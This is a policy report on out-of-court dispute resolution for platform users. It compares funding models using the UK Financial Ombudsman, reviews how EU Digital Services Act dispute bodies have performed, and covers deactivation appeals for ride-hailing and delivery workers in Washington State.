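Several bodies can specialise in different languages or kinds of dispute and compete on speed. However, they can reach different answers in identical cases, and each sees only part of any pattern across cases. They also have a reason to please whoever chooses between them, whether platforms or users. A shared intake office that assigns each case at random among the qualified bodies would remove that incentive, although users would lose the chance to pick a specialist.

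### Who pays

| Source of money | Independence | Number of disputes | Platform's incentive to settle early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per case, paid by the platform | At risk if a few platforms supply most of the income | High, because users pay nothing, but income rises too | Strong |
| Industry levy | Good if the law fixes the levy | High, and income does not rise during a surge | Weak, unless platforms with more disputes pay more |
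| Endowed trust | Good until the trust needs more money | Limited by the trust's income | None |
| Public money | Independent of platforms but not of government | Limited by the public budget | None, because taxpayers pay for the platform's mistakes |
| Small user fee | Good, but the fee covers little of the cost | Lower, including fewer valid complaints | Weak, because some users give up |

The FOS combines a levy with case fees. In 2025/26 the levy brought in £72.2 million and the case fees about £138 million. Each firm gets three free cases a year, and seven in ten of the firms that customers complained about paid no case fees. A similar allowance would protect small platforms. In April 2026 the standard fee rose to £680 and the main levy to £86 million, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget 2026/27*.

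Because a firm pays the fee even if it wins, it has a reason to get its own answer right. If 1% of a platform's refusals led to a £680 fee, the fees would average £6.80 per refusal. Reviewing every refusal a second time, at $1.74 each in wages, would pay for itself if it prevented about a fifth of the outside cases, assuming $1.33 to the pound.

A high fee can also make platforms settle too readily. A platform facing a £680 bill over one post will usually restore it, whether or not it broke a rule, and spammers would soon learn to threaten an outside complaint. A bank that settles a weak claim to avoid a fee loses its own money, but when a platform restores a scammer's account, other users bear the loss. Fees for platforms should therefore be far lower for a single post than for a closed account. The FOS plans to charge different fees depending on how far a case goes, and most of those it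 consulted supported the idea. The same approach would reward platforms for settling obvious mistakes early without making every case expensive.

A body that earns its fee only when it closes a case loses income as cases get harder. It also has an incentive to close easy cases first. In 2025/26, the Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) resolved about 46,000 fewer cases than planned, which left its income from standard case fees £29 million below budget. The FOS reduces this risk by charging eight large financial groups in advance, based on their expected share of cases, and adjusting the bill only if the actual number differs by more than 5%. It still ran a deficit of £53.4 million, and its reserves fell from £137.8 million to £82.9 million.

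A company that funds the body through an endowed trust, as Meta did with the Oversight Board, cannot cut the budget after an unwelcome ruling. But the trust's income may not keep up with a growing caseload. A trust that spent 4% of its capital annually would need about £1.7 billion to pay for a body that costs £67.5 million a year.

A small user fee works best if the body refunds it to winners. With a £10 fee, someone with an 85% chance of winning would lose £1.50 on average, and someone with a 5% chance would lose £9.50. But both must pay the £10 upfront, which is much harder for a courier who has just lost their income than for a professional spammer.

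### Do bodies that users choose favour users?

If a body earns money for each case and users choose where to take their cases, it has a reason to rule for users. Suppose one body upholds 30% of complaints and attracts 10,000 cases a year, while a more generous one upholds 50% and attracts 15,000. At £100 a case, the generous body earns £500,000 more. Rulings can shift towards users without any corruption, because the generous body can grow while the strict one closes.

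Defenders of such bodies can reply that users often choose by language or speed and know little about success rates. A high success rate may also be fair, since the cases that reach an outside body are not a random sample of the platform's decisions. If a body's rulings are not binding and it is too generous to users, platforms will ignore the rulings and users will stop coming. A regulator can also withdraw the body's certificate. The body also faces pressure to favor platforms, because the platform is a party to every case and the body needs its cooperation to get files and fees.

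These replies weaken the objection but do not answer it. Users can find the most generous body without knowing exact success rates if online forums or claims firms recommend it. Platforms may ignore good rulings as well as bad ones, so a low implementation rate does not show that a body is biased.

The FOS helps to separate the two incentives. It charges fees per case but upholds only 30% of complaints, which suggests that per-case fees alone do not make a body generous. Consumers cannot take the same complaint to a rival ombudsman, so the FOS could not attract more cases by being more generous than a competitor. Despite its industry funding, 71% of people in a December 2025 YouGov survey for the FOS trusted it to make impartial decisions.

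Under the FOS's newest charges, which began in April 2026, when a claims firm or other professional representative brings a case and the consumer wins, the financial firm pays £680 and the representative £80. When the consumer loses, the financial firm pays £500 and the representative £260, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Each side pays £180 more if it loses, so both have a reason to avoid weak cases. The total is £760 either way, which is a useful safeguard because it leaves the FOS with no financial interest in who wins. A platform scheme that charged only the loser could easily give the outside body a financial interest in ruling for users, because a platform can always pay and a user often can't.

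Random assignment would also make bias measurable. If two bodies each decided 1,000 randomly assigned cases and upheld around 30%, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four percentage points. A larger gap would show that they applied different standards, and blind rechecks by experts could settle which standard was right.

### How the FOS coped with a surge

Open cases at the Financial Ombudsman Service doubled in 2024/25, from 80,903 to 163,393. Almost half of the new cases concerned irresponsible lending or commission that lenders had paid to car dealers. Professional representatives brought half of all cases, and claimants withdrew or abandoned nearly half of the lending complaints. The service admitted in its *Plans and Budget 2025/26* that its improvements had not kept up with the volume.

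From April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service charged representatives £250 for each case after their first ten in a year, as City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports. Cases from representatives fell by two thirds, from 152,772 to 51,253, while complaints from everyone else rose by 7%. The fee seems to have deterred many weak claims. In 2024/25, the service upheld about 27% of complaints from representatives and 37% of those consumers brought themselves. The fee targeted bulk filing without charging individuals, though it may also have stopped some people who needed help to complain.

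The fall had other causes besides the fee. The FCA paused the handling of complaints about car loan commission and announced plans for a compensation scheme. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS), new commission cases then dropped from 14,400 in one quarter to 400 in the same quarter a year later. A Supreme Court ruling also clarified the law, which let the FOS resolve more than 7,000 of the waiting cases in that later quarter.

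Within the FOS, managers took over running investigators' teams so that ombudsmen could spend all their time on decisions. Caseworkers got "decision frameworks", lists of questions that guide them through common types of complaint. The FOS also gave staff AI tools for administrative work but does not use them to decide cases. The number of cases over a year old fell from 4,698 to 1,883, excluding those blocked by legal questions.

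The workforce, including contractors, grew by about 8%, but the FOS resolved 1% fewer cases because fewer were simple and more went on to an ombudsman. At the end of March 2026, 92,956 of the 157,990 open cases still could not move forward. The FOS expects 199,000 new cases in 2026/27, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS 2026/27 plans and budget* (2026). It plans to resolve 266,500, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27*. That would leave roughly 90,000 open, but the FOS missed its previous target by nearly 46,000 cases.

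### What carries over to platforms

Much of the FOS's structure would suit platforms. Users complain to the company first, investigators do most of the work, and ombudsmen handle the cases still in dispute. The company pays whether it wins or loses. Charging bulk filers would also be useful, especially now that software can write thousands of complaints. The surge also shows why an outside body needs a quick way to get answers to questions that many cases share, since hiring more staff would not have unblocked the cases waiting for an answer.

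Other features of the FOS are specific to the financial sector. Money can usually compensate a bank customer months later, but a post restored that late may be worthless. The FOS can also rely on a specialist regulator and its detailed rules. A platform writes its own rules, so the outside body must decide whether to apply them as written or test them against a higher standard, such as human rights law.

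The FOS's income is also more widely spread. It received complaints about 3,322 firms in 2025/26, while a platform body might depend on three or four companies for nearly all its money. If one of them stopped paying, the body could fail. A legal duty to pay is therefore more important for platforms than for banks.

### Australia's long debate

Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, recommended an ombudsman for digital platforms in 2019 (UTS). In December 2023, the government supported in principle an independent external scheme for consumers and small businesses, along with mandatory standards for platforms' own complaint handling (Australian Treasury, 2023). The ACCC repeated its call in the final report of its five-year inquiry (ACCC, *Regulatory reform in digital platform markets is needed to improve competition*). In May 2026, the ACCC and three other regulators again backed minimum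 standards for platforms' internal complaint handling (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Platform Regulators Forum issued joint statement on internal dispute resolution standards*).

People have been complaining about digital platforms to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which cannot help them. Its *Digital platforms complaints insights* describes complaints from January 2023 to August 2025 about hacked accounts and lockouts, problems the office already handles when they involve phone companies. Cynthia Gebert, who heads the office, told the Australian press that users want help because platforms send them standard or AI-generated answers. Her office would run the proposed scheme, so it has an interest in it. Meta's spokesperson supported the model "in principle" but wanted it to avoid overlapping with existing complaint schemes, according to Biometric Update's *Australia gets conflicting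 feedback on Digital Duty of Care*.

Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law in late November 2026 without creating the ombudsman. Complaints can go to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, or to the courts, and the government may appoint an ombudsman later, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. The law also cuts the time companies have to respond to direct complaints from 48 hours to 24. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports that users gain a right to sue, but few will use it over one wrongly closed account.

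Australia already has an outside body for scam disputes. Digital platforms had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority for these disputes from 1 September 2026, according to Information Age's *Scammed?*. The authority resolved 10,400 scam complaints in 2023/24, taking 57 days on average, and can now divide liability between a bank and a platform. Australia has therefore started with disputes over sums of money, like those the FOS handles, and still has no ombudsman for people whose accounts were wrongly closed by a platform.

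### Staff and budget at platform scale

The FOS resolved 224,261 cases in 2025/26 with an average of 1,572 investigators, or about 143 cases each. If an investigator has 120 productive hours a month, that is roughly ten hours per case. Across all staff and contractors, the FOS resolved about 72 cases per person.

Over about two years, platforms refused around 115 million internal appeals in the EU, or about 57.5 million a year. The invented platform, with careful reviewers, refuses about 2.3 million a year. The table shows what an outside body would need if it worked at the FOS's pace and cost.

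| Share of refused appeals that reach the body | Cases a year | Investigators | All staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented platform, 0.1% | 2,300 | 16 | 32 | £2.7 million |
| Invented platform, 1% | 23,000 | 161 | 321 | £27 million |
| Invented platform, 10% | 230,000 | 1,610 | 3,209 | £270 million |
| All EU appeals, 0.1% | 57,500 | 403 | 803 | £67.5 million |
| All EU appeals, 1% | 575,000 | 4,031 | 8,033 | £675 million |
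| All EU appeals, 10% | 5.75 million | 40,306 | 80,330 | £6.75 billion |

At 10%, the invented platform alone would need a body slightly larger than the FOS, and the EU would need one over 25 times as large. At 0.1%, a single national ombudsman's office could handle the number of cases from the whole EU.

Most platform disputes should take much less than ten hours. If they needed a tenth of the FOS's staff and money per case, handling 1% of EU appeals would require about 800 people and £67.5 million a year. The savings would be smaller for account closures that depend on identity documents or years of sales records, and for languages with too few cases to keep a specialist busy. Surges in appeals would also raise costs.

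Even at full FOS cost, an outside body that heard 1% of refused appeals would add only about £12 to the average cost of a refusal. The large platforms could afford that, but they could save much of it by correcting more mistakes themselves. For the EU, hiring 8,000 qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money.

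## How Europe's dispute settlement bodies have performed

The EU has ten outside bodies that handle disputes with platforms under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe, the busiest of those with published figures, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. Its reviewers saw the disputed content in only 28% of those cases, and the rest were default decisions in the user's favor.

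### What Article 21 requires

An organisation that wants to settle disputes applies for certification to the regulator in its own EU country. According to the European Commission, it must be independent of platforms and users, know the relevant law or platform rules, work online and efficiently, and pay its reviewers the same whatever they decide. Certification lasts up to five years and is valid across the EU, but may cover only some platforms, languages or kinds of dispute.

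Users can go to any body whose certificate covers their dispute without first appealing to the platform, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. If they win, the platform reimburses their reasonable expenses and any fee they paid, and if they lose, they do not have to pay the platform's costs. Bodies therefore typically charge only the platform, whatever the outcome, unless the user manifestly acted in bad faith, according to the law firm Freshfields' *DSA decoded 8 out of court dispute resolution settlement a new regime*. The fee must be reasonable and may not exceed the body's costs.

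A dispute settlement body can extend the usual 90-day limit for a ruling to 180 days, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The ruling binds neither side, but both must engage with the body in good faith. A platform may refuse to engage if a dispute over the same content on the same grounds has already been resolved. The Digital Services Act does not explain what good faith requires after a ruling, so it is unclear whether a platform complies if it answers every letter but rejects every ruling.

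### One dispute from start to finish

In December 2025, a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes asked Appeals Centre Europe to review Facebook's removal of a picture (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026).

The photographer first had to create an account and fill in a short form, which is available in seven languages but not Czech. Under Appeals Centre Europe's *Rules of Procedure*, users identify the decision by the platform's reference number, or by a username and link, and can argue their case in up to 3,500 characters. They also confirm that no court or other body is dealing with the same dispute.

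Staff then check whether the dispute is eligible. The centre does not decide whether content is illegal, and it rejects disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright and child sexual abuse material. It would turn away many of the people in the earlier account-ban stories because Meta had accused them of posting child exploitation material.

The centre then asks the platform for the content, the reasons for its decision and any context, such as the photograph that a comment refers to. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. If the disputed post is still online, a reviewer can open the user's link instead, but in this case Facebook had taken the picture down.

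The reviewer checked the picture against Meta's rules. It showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, as the rules required, so the centre recommended restoring it for users over 18. Meta did so in March 2026. A harder case would have gone to a specialist, who could also consider the platform's stated values and fundamental rights.

Other complainants win but get no remedy. In March 2026, International Media Support, a non-profit that supports journalism, complained about a TikTok video that used AI to attribute false statements about the war in Ukraine to a newsreader. The centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

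### What Appeals Centre Europe reviewed

Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-off grant from the Oversight Board's trust. Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) concludes that the centre is independent of both Meta and the trust. When the centre applied, all three of its non-executive directors were also trustees. The regulator certified it in September 2024, but its published reasons rely partly on three unconnected directors who joined in early 2025. RTÉ reports that platform fees now fund the centre.

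From April 2025 to March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. About 82% of the eligible disputes concerned Meta's services. The centre took 65 days on average to issue a decision.

| Dispute | Eligible | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | Over 5,000 | Under 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
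| User's own content removed | About 2,000 | Almost 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Someone else's content left up | Almost 5,000 | About 2,160 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

The centre does not publish the number of default decisions on suspensions, but subtracting the other two types from the total leaves about 5,000.

Suspension disputes, where users had the most to lose, were therefore the least likely to be reviewed. Fewer than 3% of eligible ones ended in a decision on the content. For Facebook and Instagram, Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The centre reports that platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, even though the user had given all the details the platforms had agreed were enough. In other cases they sent only the text of the user's profile.

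Disputes about posts left up fared better partly because reviewers could open the link themselves. So the 2,907 reviewed decisions are not a representative sample of the disputes the centre received, let alone of the platforms' decisions. The 35% figure for suspensions is especially uncertain. Platforms may have sent the content mainly when it was easy to find or clearly broke the rules, and a platform with a weak case can avoid a reasoned ruling against it by sending nothing.

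If the centre had seen the content in all 7,378 default cases, its overturn rate could have been anywhere from 17%, if it had always agreed with the platform, to 88%, if it had always disagreed. The default decisions still count against the platforms, which failed thousands of times to provide what a review needs. But a default decision gives the user only a formal win, and the centre says it hears every week from people frustrated by this.

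Even a reviewed suspension may get too little scrutiny, because the centre asks for the last piece of content that allegedly broke the rules. If a platform closed an account after ten strikes and wrongly imposed the third, checking only the tenth would miss the mistake.

### Who brings the disputes

Campaign groups file many of the complaints about content that platforms left up. Three of them, digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases in which the centre reviewed such content. It ruled against the platform in 68% of them. If all these cases fell within the reporting year, these three groups brought over a third of all disputes the centre reviewed.

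These groups know the platforms' rules, can choose clear violations and sometimes want evidence for a campaign, so their success rate cannot show how often platforms wrongly reject an ordinary user's report. The same limit applies to the 15-month test in HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025), in which the German campaign group filed its own reports, complaints and disputes and found serious deficiencies.

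The three groups' disputes raised the overturn rate for content left up from about 58% to 63%, and the overall rate from about 54% to 59%. Nearly all of that increase could come from the subject of their complaints, so it doesn't show that the groups win only because they pick easy cases. In its 1,433 reviewed decisions on content reported as hate speech and left up, the centre overturned the platform's decision 70% of the time. If all the groups' disputes were about hate speech, other complainants won more often than the groups in that category, about 75% of the time, although some of them were campaigners too.

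The centre overturned 48% of platform decisions across its other reviewed disputes. The overall rate of 59% therefore depends heavily on how many people complain about hate speech. The rate was only 31% for misinformation that platforms had left up, so the centre does not simply side with whoever complains.

The language of the content is another source of doubt. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak, and the centre overturned 84% of those it reviewed. The centre's regulator accepted that it could use machine translation to review content outside its working languages if it regularly checked the quality of the translations and hired human translators where the software fell short. Slurs and irony are hard to translate, so Slovak-speaking experts should recheck a sample. But platforms that rely on translation for small languages face the same difficulty, and digiQ's results may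 reflect a real weakness in their moderation.

### User Rights and its two measures of success

User Rights, a Berlin company, has settled social media disputes since 2024 and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Pinterest. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and three co-authors, analyses the company's 2025 figures. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and the other three work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both companies would gain if platforms took dispute settlement more seriously.

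User Rights received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 inadmissible, about half of these because they fell outside Article 21. It found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but that figure, like the Appeals Centre's totals, includes cases in which nobody reviewed the content. In cases where the platform should have supplied restricted content, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those decisions favoured the user. When it carried out a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform in 72.1% of cases.

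This is higher than the Appeals Centre's 59%, but the two bodies handle different disputes, so the gap does not show that one is more generous.

User Rights also encourages early settlement. At the start of a case, it sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before User Rights rules. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, but the share was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. Early reversal is the best result for users because they get a remedy quickly and do not depend on the platform obeying a ruling.

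User Rights measures its effectiveness in two ways. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ends up treating the content as User Rights thinks it should, including early settlements, rulings for the user that the platform carries out, and rulings that the platform was right. The second includes only cases in which users get what they asked for.

Suppose a body concludes 100 cases. The platform settles 30 early, and the body sides with the platform in 20 and with the user in 50. The platform implements 10 of the 50 rulings against it. The first measure is then 60% and the second is 40%, but the implementation rate for rulings against the platform is only 20%. A platform could score well on the first measure even if it implemented none of those rulings.

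| Platform | Outcome in line with User Rights' view | User got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | About 13% | Below 7% |
| All platforms | 64.9% | Not given |

The law doesn't explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, since both companies are subject to the same rules, under which rulings are non-binding. Differences in the disputes could explain part of it, but Meta's result also means that early settlements must have ended fewer than 7% of its cases. Non-binding rulings can evidently help most users or almost none, depending on whether the platform cooperates.

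TikTok's result does not hold for every dispute. Appeals Centre Europe sent its decisions in the three campaign groups' cases to Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and knows of only a handful that the platforms implemented. They rejected the others or did not reply. The companies may be more willing to restore a user's own post than to remove someone else's, or some may have acted without telling the centre. The centre still receives no consistent information on implementation, so it cannot calculate how often platforms implement its decisions.

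Platforms must publish the number of disputes taken to settlement bodies, the outcomes, the median time taken and the share of rulings they implement. Comparing these reports with the bodies' counts could settle some of the uncertainty. A regulator could also ask for a list of implemented rulings and check a sample, which would be easy when the content is public.

### The smaller bodies

Most of the other bodies are too small or too new to support firm conclusions. The Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia, which takes Slovak, Czech and English disputes, concluded 165 proceedings, and platforms settled 16 of them early. Eder and colleagues report that the Hub complained of brief, standardised replies from platforms and could not easily tell whether platforms followed its rulings.

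The Austrian public agency RTR found that complicated registration with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. Hungary's body, Online Platform Vitarendező Tanács, works only in Hungarian, and its electronic link to the platform it deals with most had technical faults throughout 2025. The body usually recommended lifting the restriction, but it turned away users whose accounts the platform had suspended after a hacking attack, because it could not identify a decision it could review.

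Some bodies fill gaps left by the larger ones. Malta's ADROIT covers online shops, booking sites and games, and Germany's Platform Control covers Google Maps, Reddit and dating apps. ADR Center in Italy and ADR Point in Greece each accept disputes in more than a dozen languages. Ireland's second body, Impress Dispute Resolutions, planned to hear English-language disputes about certain kinds of illegal content from August 2026, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*.

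Because of this variety, a user whose language is covered may still find no body that handles disputes with their platform. The variety also supports a concern that CCIA Europe's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) raised on behalf of technology companies, that bodies with different levels of expertise might decide inconsistently. Google, Meta and TikTok have since warned of inconsistency and abuse, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity*. Nobody has yet published a test in which several bodies decide the same cases, so the extent of any inconsistency is unknown.

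### Why platforms refuse to take part

YouTube initially sent Appeals Centre Europe no content, and by August 2025 the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. According to the news story *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson said the centre lacked "the privacy safeguards necessary for us to share the user data". The concern was reasonable, because removed posts can contain private information about people outside the dispute. But it left many users without a proper review while the two sides negotiated. They later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items after October 2025.

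Most of the remaining arguments are about which disputes Article 21 covers. The certified bodies answer them in a joint paper, the ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), which quotes replies from platforms. The network's members earn fees from the disputes they accept, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the law.

The Digital Services Act covers decisions that a platform takes because information from the user is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Platforms argue that many account suspensions fall outside Article 21 because they suspended the users for their behaviour, not for information they provided. The dispute settlement bodies accept this argument for phishing, malware, logins from blocked devices and crimes committed elsewhere. They reject it for accounts suspended for accumulating too many strikes over posts,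 or for impersonating somebody through a name and picture.

The bodies have the better argument on strikes, because each strike began with a decision about content, and adding strikes together does not change that. Impersonation is a less clear case, since a platform may also rely on technical signals. But a platform with such evidence can describe it, and the replies the network quotes contain no facts about the individual case. One mentions "account integrity and authenticity" policies, although Meta has no single policy of that name.

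*Expired restrictions.* In one case, a platform removed a user's post about an election candidate on 26 November, the day after it was posted, and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. The platform then refused to engage because the restriction had ended. Platforms make the same argument about content that disappears after 24 hours. Such content can't be restored, but the user may still have a strike. If expiry ended the right to a review, platforms could also avoid outside scrutiny by keeping restrictions short.

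YouTube maintains that its comments are outside the scope of the Act, and a major video platform told the bodies that comments are an "ancillary feature". The Act exempts hosting that is a minor, purely ancillary part of another service, and gives a newspaper's comment section as a possible example. That example fits YouTube poorly because YouTube's main service is publishing users' material. The bodies continue to accept disputes about comments while they wait for guidance.

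Platforms also refuse cases because the user's original report was too vague, or because account data places the user outside the EU. Either can be a sound reason. The network objects that the platforms designed the forms users fill in, and that a person can live outside the EU but work in it, for example by living in Switzerland and working in France. It wants platforms to give evidence for each refusal.

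Some platforms want to exclude disputes over decisions more than six months old, saying that data protection law requires them to delete account data. The dispute settlement bodies' network replies that Article 21 sets no time limit and that platforms keep records of strikes for more than six months. This reply is fair, but Appeals Centre Europe, a member of the network, also rejects disputes about removals and suspensions more than six months old.

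Finally, platforms worry that sharing related material, such as the video a disputed comment was posted under, would breach data protection law. The bodies argue that the duty to engage in good faith provides a legal basis for sharing it. They are right that a comment can be impossible to judge without the video, but this does not justify sending a whole account history in a dispute over one post.

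### What a ruling costs

When Appeals Centre Europe opened, its rules set a fee of €95 for each decision. Users paid €5, refunded if they won, but the centre now charges them nothing, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *WE’RE HERE TO HELP*. The rules do not specify whether platforms also owe €95 for a default decision, so the next table calculates the year's fees with and without default decisions.

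| | Platforms pay for every decision | Platforms pay only for reviewed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Total fees | €977,000 | €276,000 |
| Per decision | €95 | €27 |
| Per reviewed decision | €336 | €95 |
| Per reversal after review | €570 | €161 |
| Per implemented reversal, if platforms implement half | €1,140 | €322 |
| Per implemented reversal, if platforms implement a tenth | €5,700 | €1,610 |

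The last two rows use hypothetical implementation rates and leave out default decisions that platforms implement. For the three campaign groups, the result could be worse. If "a handful" of implemented rulings means ten, and each of 1,000 decisions cost €95, platforms would have paid €9,500 for every post they removed.

If default decisions are free, platforms saved about €701,000 in a year by not sending content. If default decisions cost €95, the same as a review, they would bring in 72% of the centre's fees for much less work, and the centre would be financially worse off whenever platforms cooperated. Charging less for default decisions than for reviews, and having a regulator fine platforms that withhold content, would avoid both problems.

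ADR Center's *Service Fees* lists no charge for inadmissible cases, €250 if the platform settles before a decision, €500 for a standard decision and up to €1,500 for a complex one. A platform that ignores the case still owes the full fee, so it saves nothing by staying silent and has a reason to settle early. But a standard decision costs more than five times what the Appeals Centre charges.

At User Rights, how much a platform spends for each user who gets a remedy depends mostly on the platform's own behaviour. With an illustrative flat fee of €100 a case, which pays for the same work whichever platform is involved, each successful outcome would cost TikTok about €145, LinkedIn €189 and Meta over €1,400.

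Regulators have some control over prices. Coimisiún na Meán compared the Appeals Centre's fees with its estimated costs before certifying it, and continues to monitor the fees. Germany caps User Rights' fees, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Freshfields thinks platforms may challenge invoices in court, because nobody has settled what a reasonable fee is or how far a body may seek to make a profit.

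### Few users reach an outside body

The Appeals Centre's 12,400 eligible disputes and User Rights' 4,468 admissible cases come to about 16,900 in roughly a year, or about one for every 3,400 internal appeals that platforms refuse in the EU. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and some users skip the internal appeal. The Appeals Centre received about 1,600 eligible disputes in March 2026, nine times as many as in April 2025.

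Many users do not know that these bodies exist. The ODS Network describes a platform that announces a temporary suspension without mentioning the bodies, and another that hides the information behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". TikTok told the network that it expected to improve its notices by the end of 2025, but did not answer a follow-up in December. Appeals Centre Europe received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in seven months.

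Clearer notices would bring in more disputes than the bodies could handle at first. The Appeals Centre may temporarily limit how many disputes it accepts about a platform, and users it turned away would have to find another body. If platforms kept withholding content, most of the extra disputes about suspensions would end in default decisions.

Platforms, certified bodies, national regulators and the European Commission are discussing recommendations on best practice, and the Commission has hired Milieu Consulting for a study. The discussions and the study were still under way in May 2026, when the ODS Network submitted its joint paper. The network and an industry group, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, are drafting a list of the material that platforms should send for each type of dispute. They hope this material will be enough in at least 80% of cases, but they have not yet agreed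 on what counts as related content.

The network also wants platforms to keep the evidence behind a permanent suspension for at least 360 days, and regulators to specify which expenses users can recover. Campaign groups would benefit most from clear rules on expenses, since they could claim the cost of preparing their complaints. The network argues that this would improve the quality of complaints organisations file on users' behalf, which nobody currently checks. Reimbursement could also lead to more complaints, so a sensible rule would cover only careful submissions and cap the amount.

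## Appeals by drivers, couriers and sellers cut off by a platform

Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of 65 days to issue a ruling, which the platform can ignore. That is little help to a courier who has to pay rent this month. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use the term "deactivation" for cutting off a worker. Deactivation is much rarer than removing a post but does far more harm. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* describes a survey of 341 deactivated Uber and Lyft drivers in New York. Driving was the main source of income for 95% of them, and 88% had bought cars for the job.

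These appeals also require different evidence from content appeals. A reviewer can often decide a content appeal by reading the post, but a dispute over a driver may depend on what happened in a car. One driver said in the survey that he had pulled over and asked a vomiting passenger to get out, and that she then accused him of sexual harassment. A reviewer can't decide that case from the complaint alone and needs the driver's account, the messages between the two, the route data and any dash-cam footage.

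### From notice to back pay

A full procedure has six steps, though few schemes include them all.

1. The company tells the driver what it believes happened, which rule this broke and how to appeal. In Washington State, the notice must go out by email and through an accessible system, under the Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-128-99100*.
2. The driver sees the evidence. Among the New York drivers cut off over customer complaints, 42% at Uber and 33% at Lyft said they never learned when the incidents had occurred. Without a date, a driver cannot look for the right dash-cam footage.
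3. The driver challenges the decision inside the company. At Lyft, a second member of the safety team reviews the evidence.
4. A representative helps the driver request records and present the case. In its *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, Drivers Union, which represents drivers in Seattle, argues that rights have little effect without such support. It provides the support, so it has an interest in saying so, but a driver who speaks little English would probably struggle against a company's lawyers.
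5. Someone independent of the company hears both sides and can order it to reinstate the driver.
6. A driver who wins receives back pay for the lost earnings, minus costs such as fuel that the driver did not have to pay.

Back pay also gives the company a reason to decide quickly. New York City set a minimum of $22.13 an hour for app delivery workers from April 2026, according to *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers* (2026), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). At that rate, someone who normally works 40 hours a week loses about $885 for each week of a wrongful deactivation.

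### Washington State and Seattle

In 2021, Seattle became the first place in the US to let ride-hailing drivers challenge a deactivation through arbitration, according to *Deactivation with and without Representation*, an evaluation of the scheme. Drivers Union ran a resolution centre that represented drivers. About 80% of those it helped got their accounts back, according to a University of Washington study described in The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*.

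The drivers who got back on the platform had been suspended for a median of 111 days. At New York's minimum pay rate for delivery workers, a full-time worker would lose about $14,000 in that time. Drivers with strong cases may have been more likely to seek help, so the 80% does not show how many deactivations were wrongful, or how many of these drivers would have succeeded on their own.

A Washington state law later moved these cases to a statewide Driver Resource Center, also run by Drivers Union. State law requires the centre to be a non-profit that drivers have a right to join and that has experience representing drivers in deactivation appeals. Seattle's scheme was the first of its kind, so few other organisations could have had that experience.

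Drivers in Washington state can appeal if they lose access to a platform for at least three consecutive days, according to *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections* by L&I, the state's labour department. Each company agrees an appeal procedure with the Driver Resource Center, and L&I must approve it. L&I approved the first, with Uber, in September 2023 (Washington L&I's *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*).

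The agreement covers about 35,000 drivers, but they cannot appeal a deactivation for assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud or driving under the influence, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. This keeps the most dangerous cases out of the process, but it also excludes drivers whom a passenger has falsely accused. They may need a hearing most, because the accusation is serious and no document can settle it. If the company's description of the incident determines whether a driver can appeal, access to outside review depends on the judgement being reviewed.

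Seattle has since extended protection to other app-based workers. An ordinance that took effect on 1 January 2025 makes some deactivations unlawful. Companies must also give workers a policy describing what conduct can lead to deactivation, and the policy must be reasonably related to safe and efficient operations (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources*). Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, challenged the ordinance, but a federal appeals court ruled for the city (City of Seattle, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge*).

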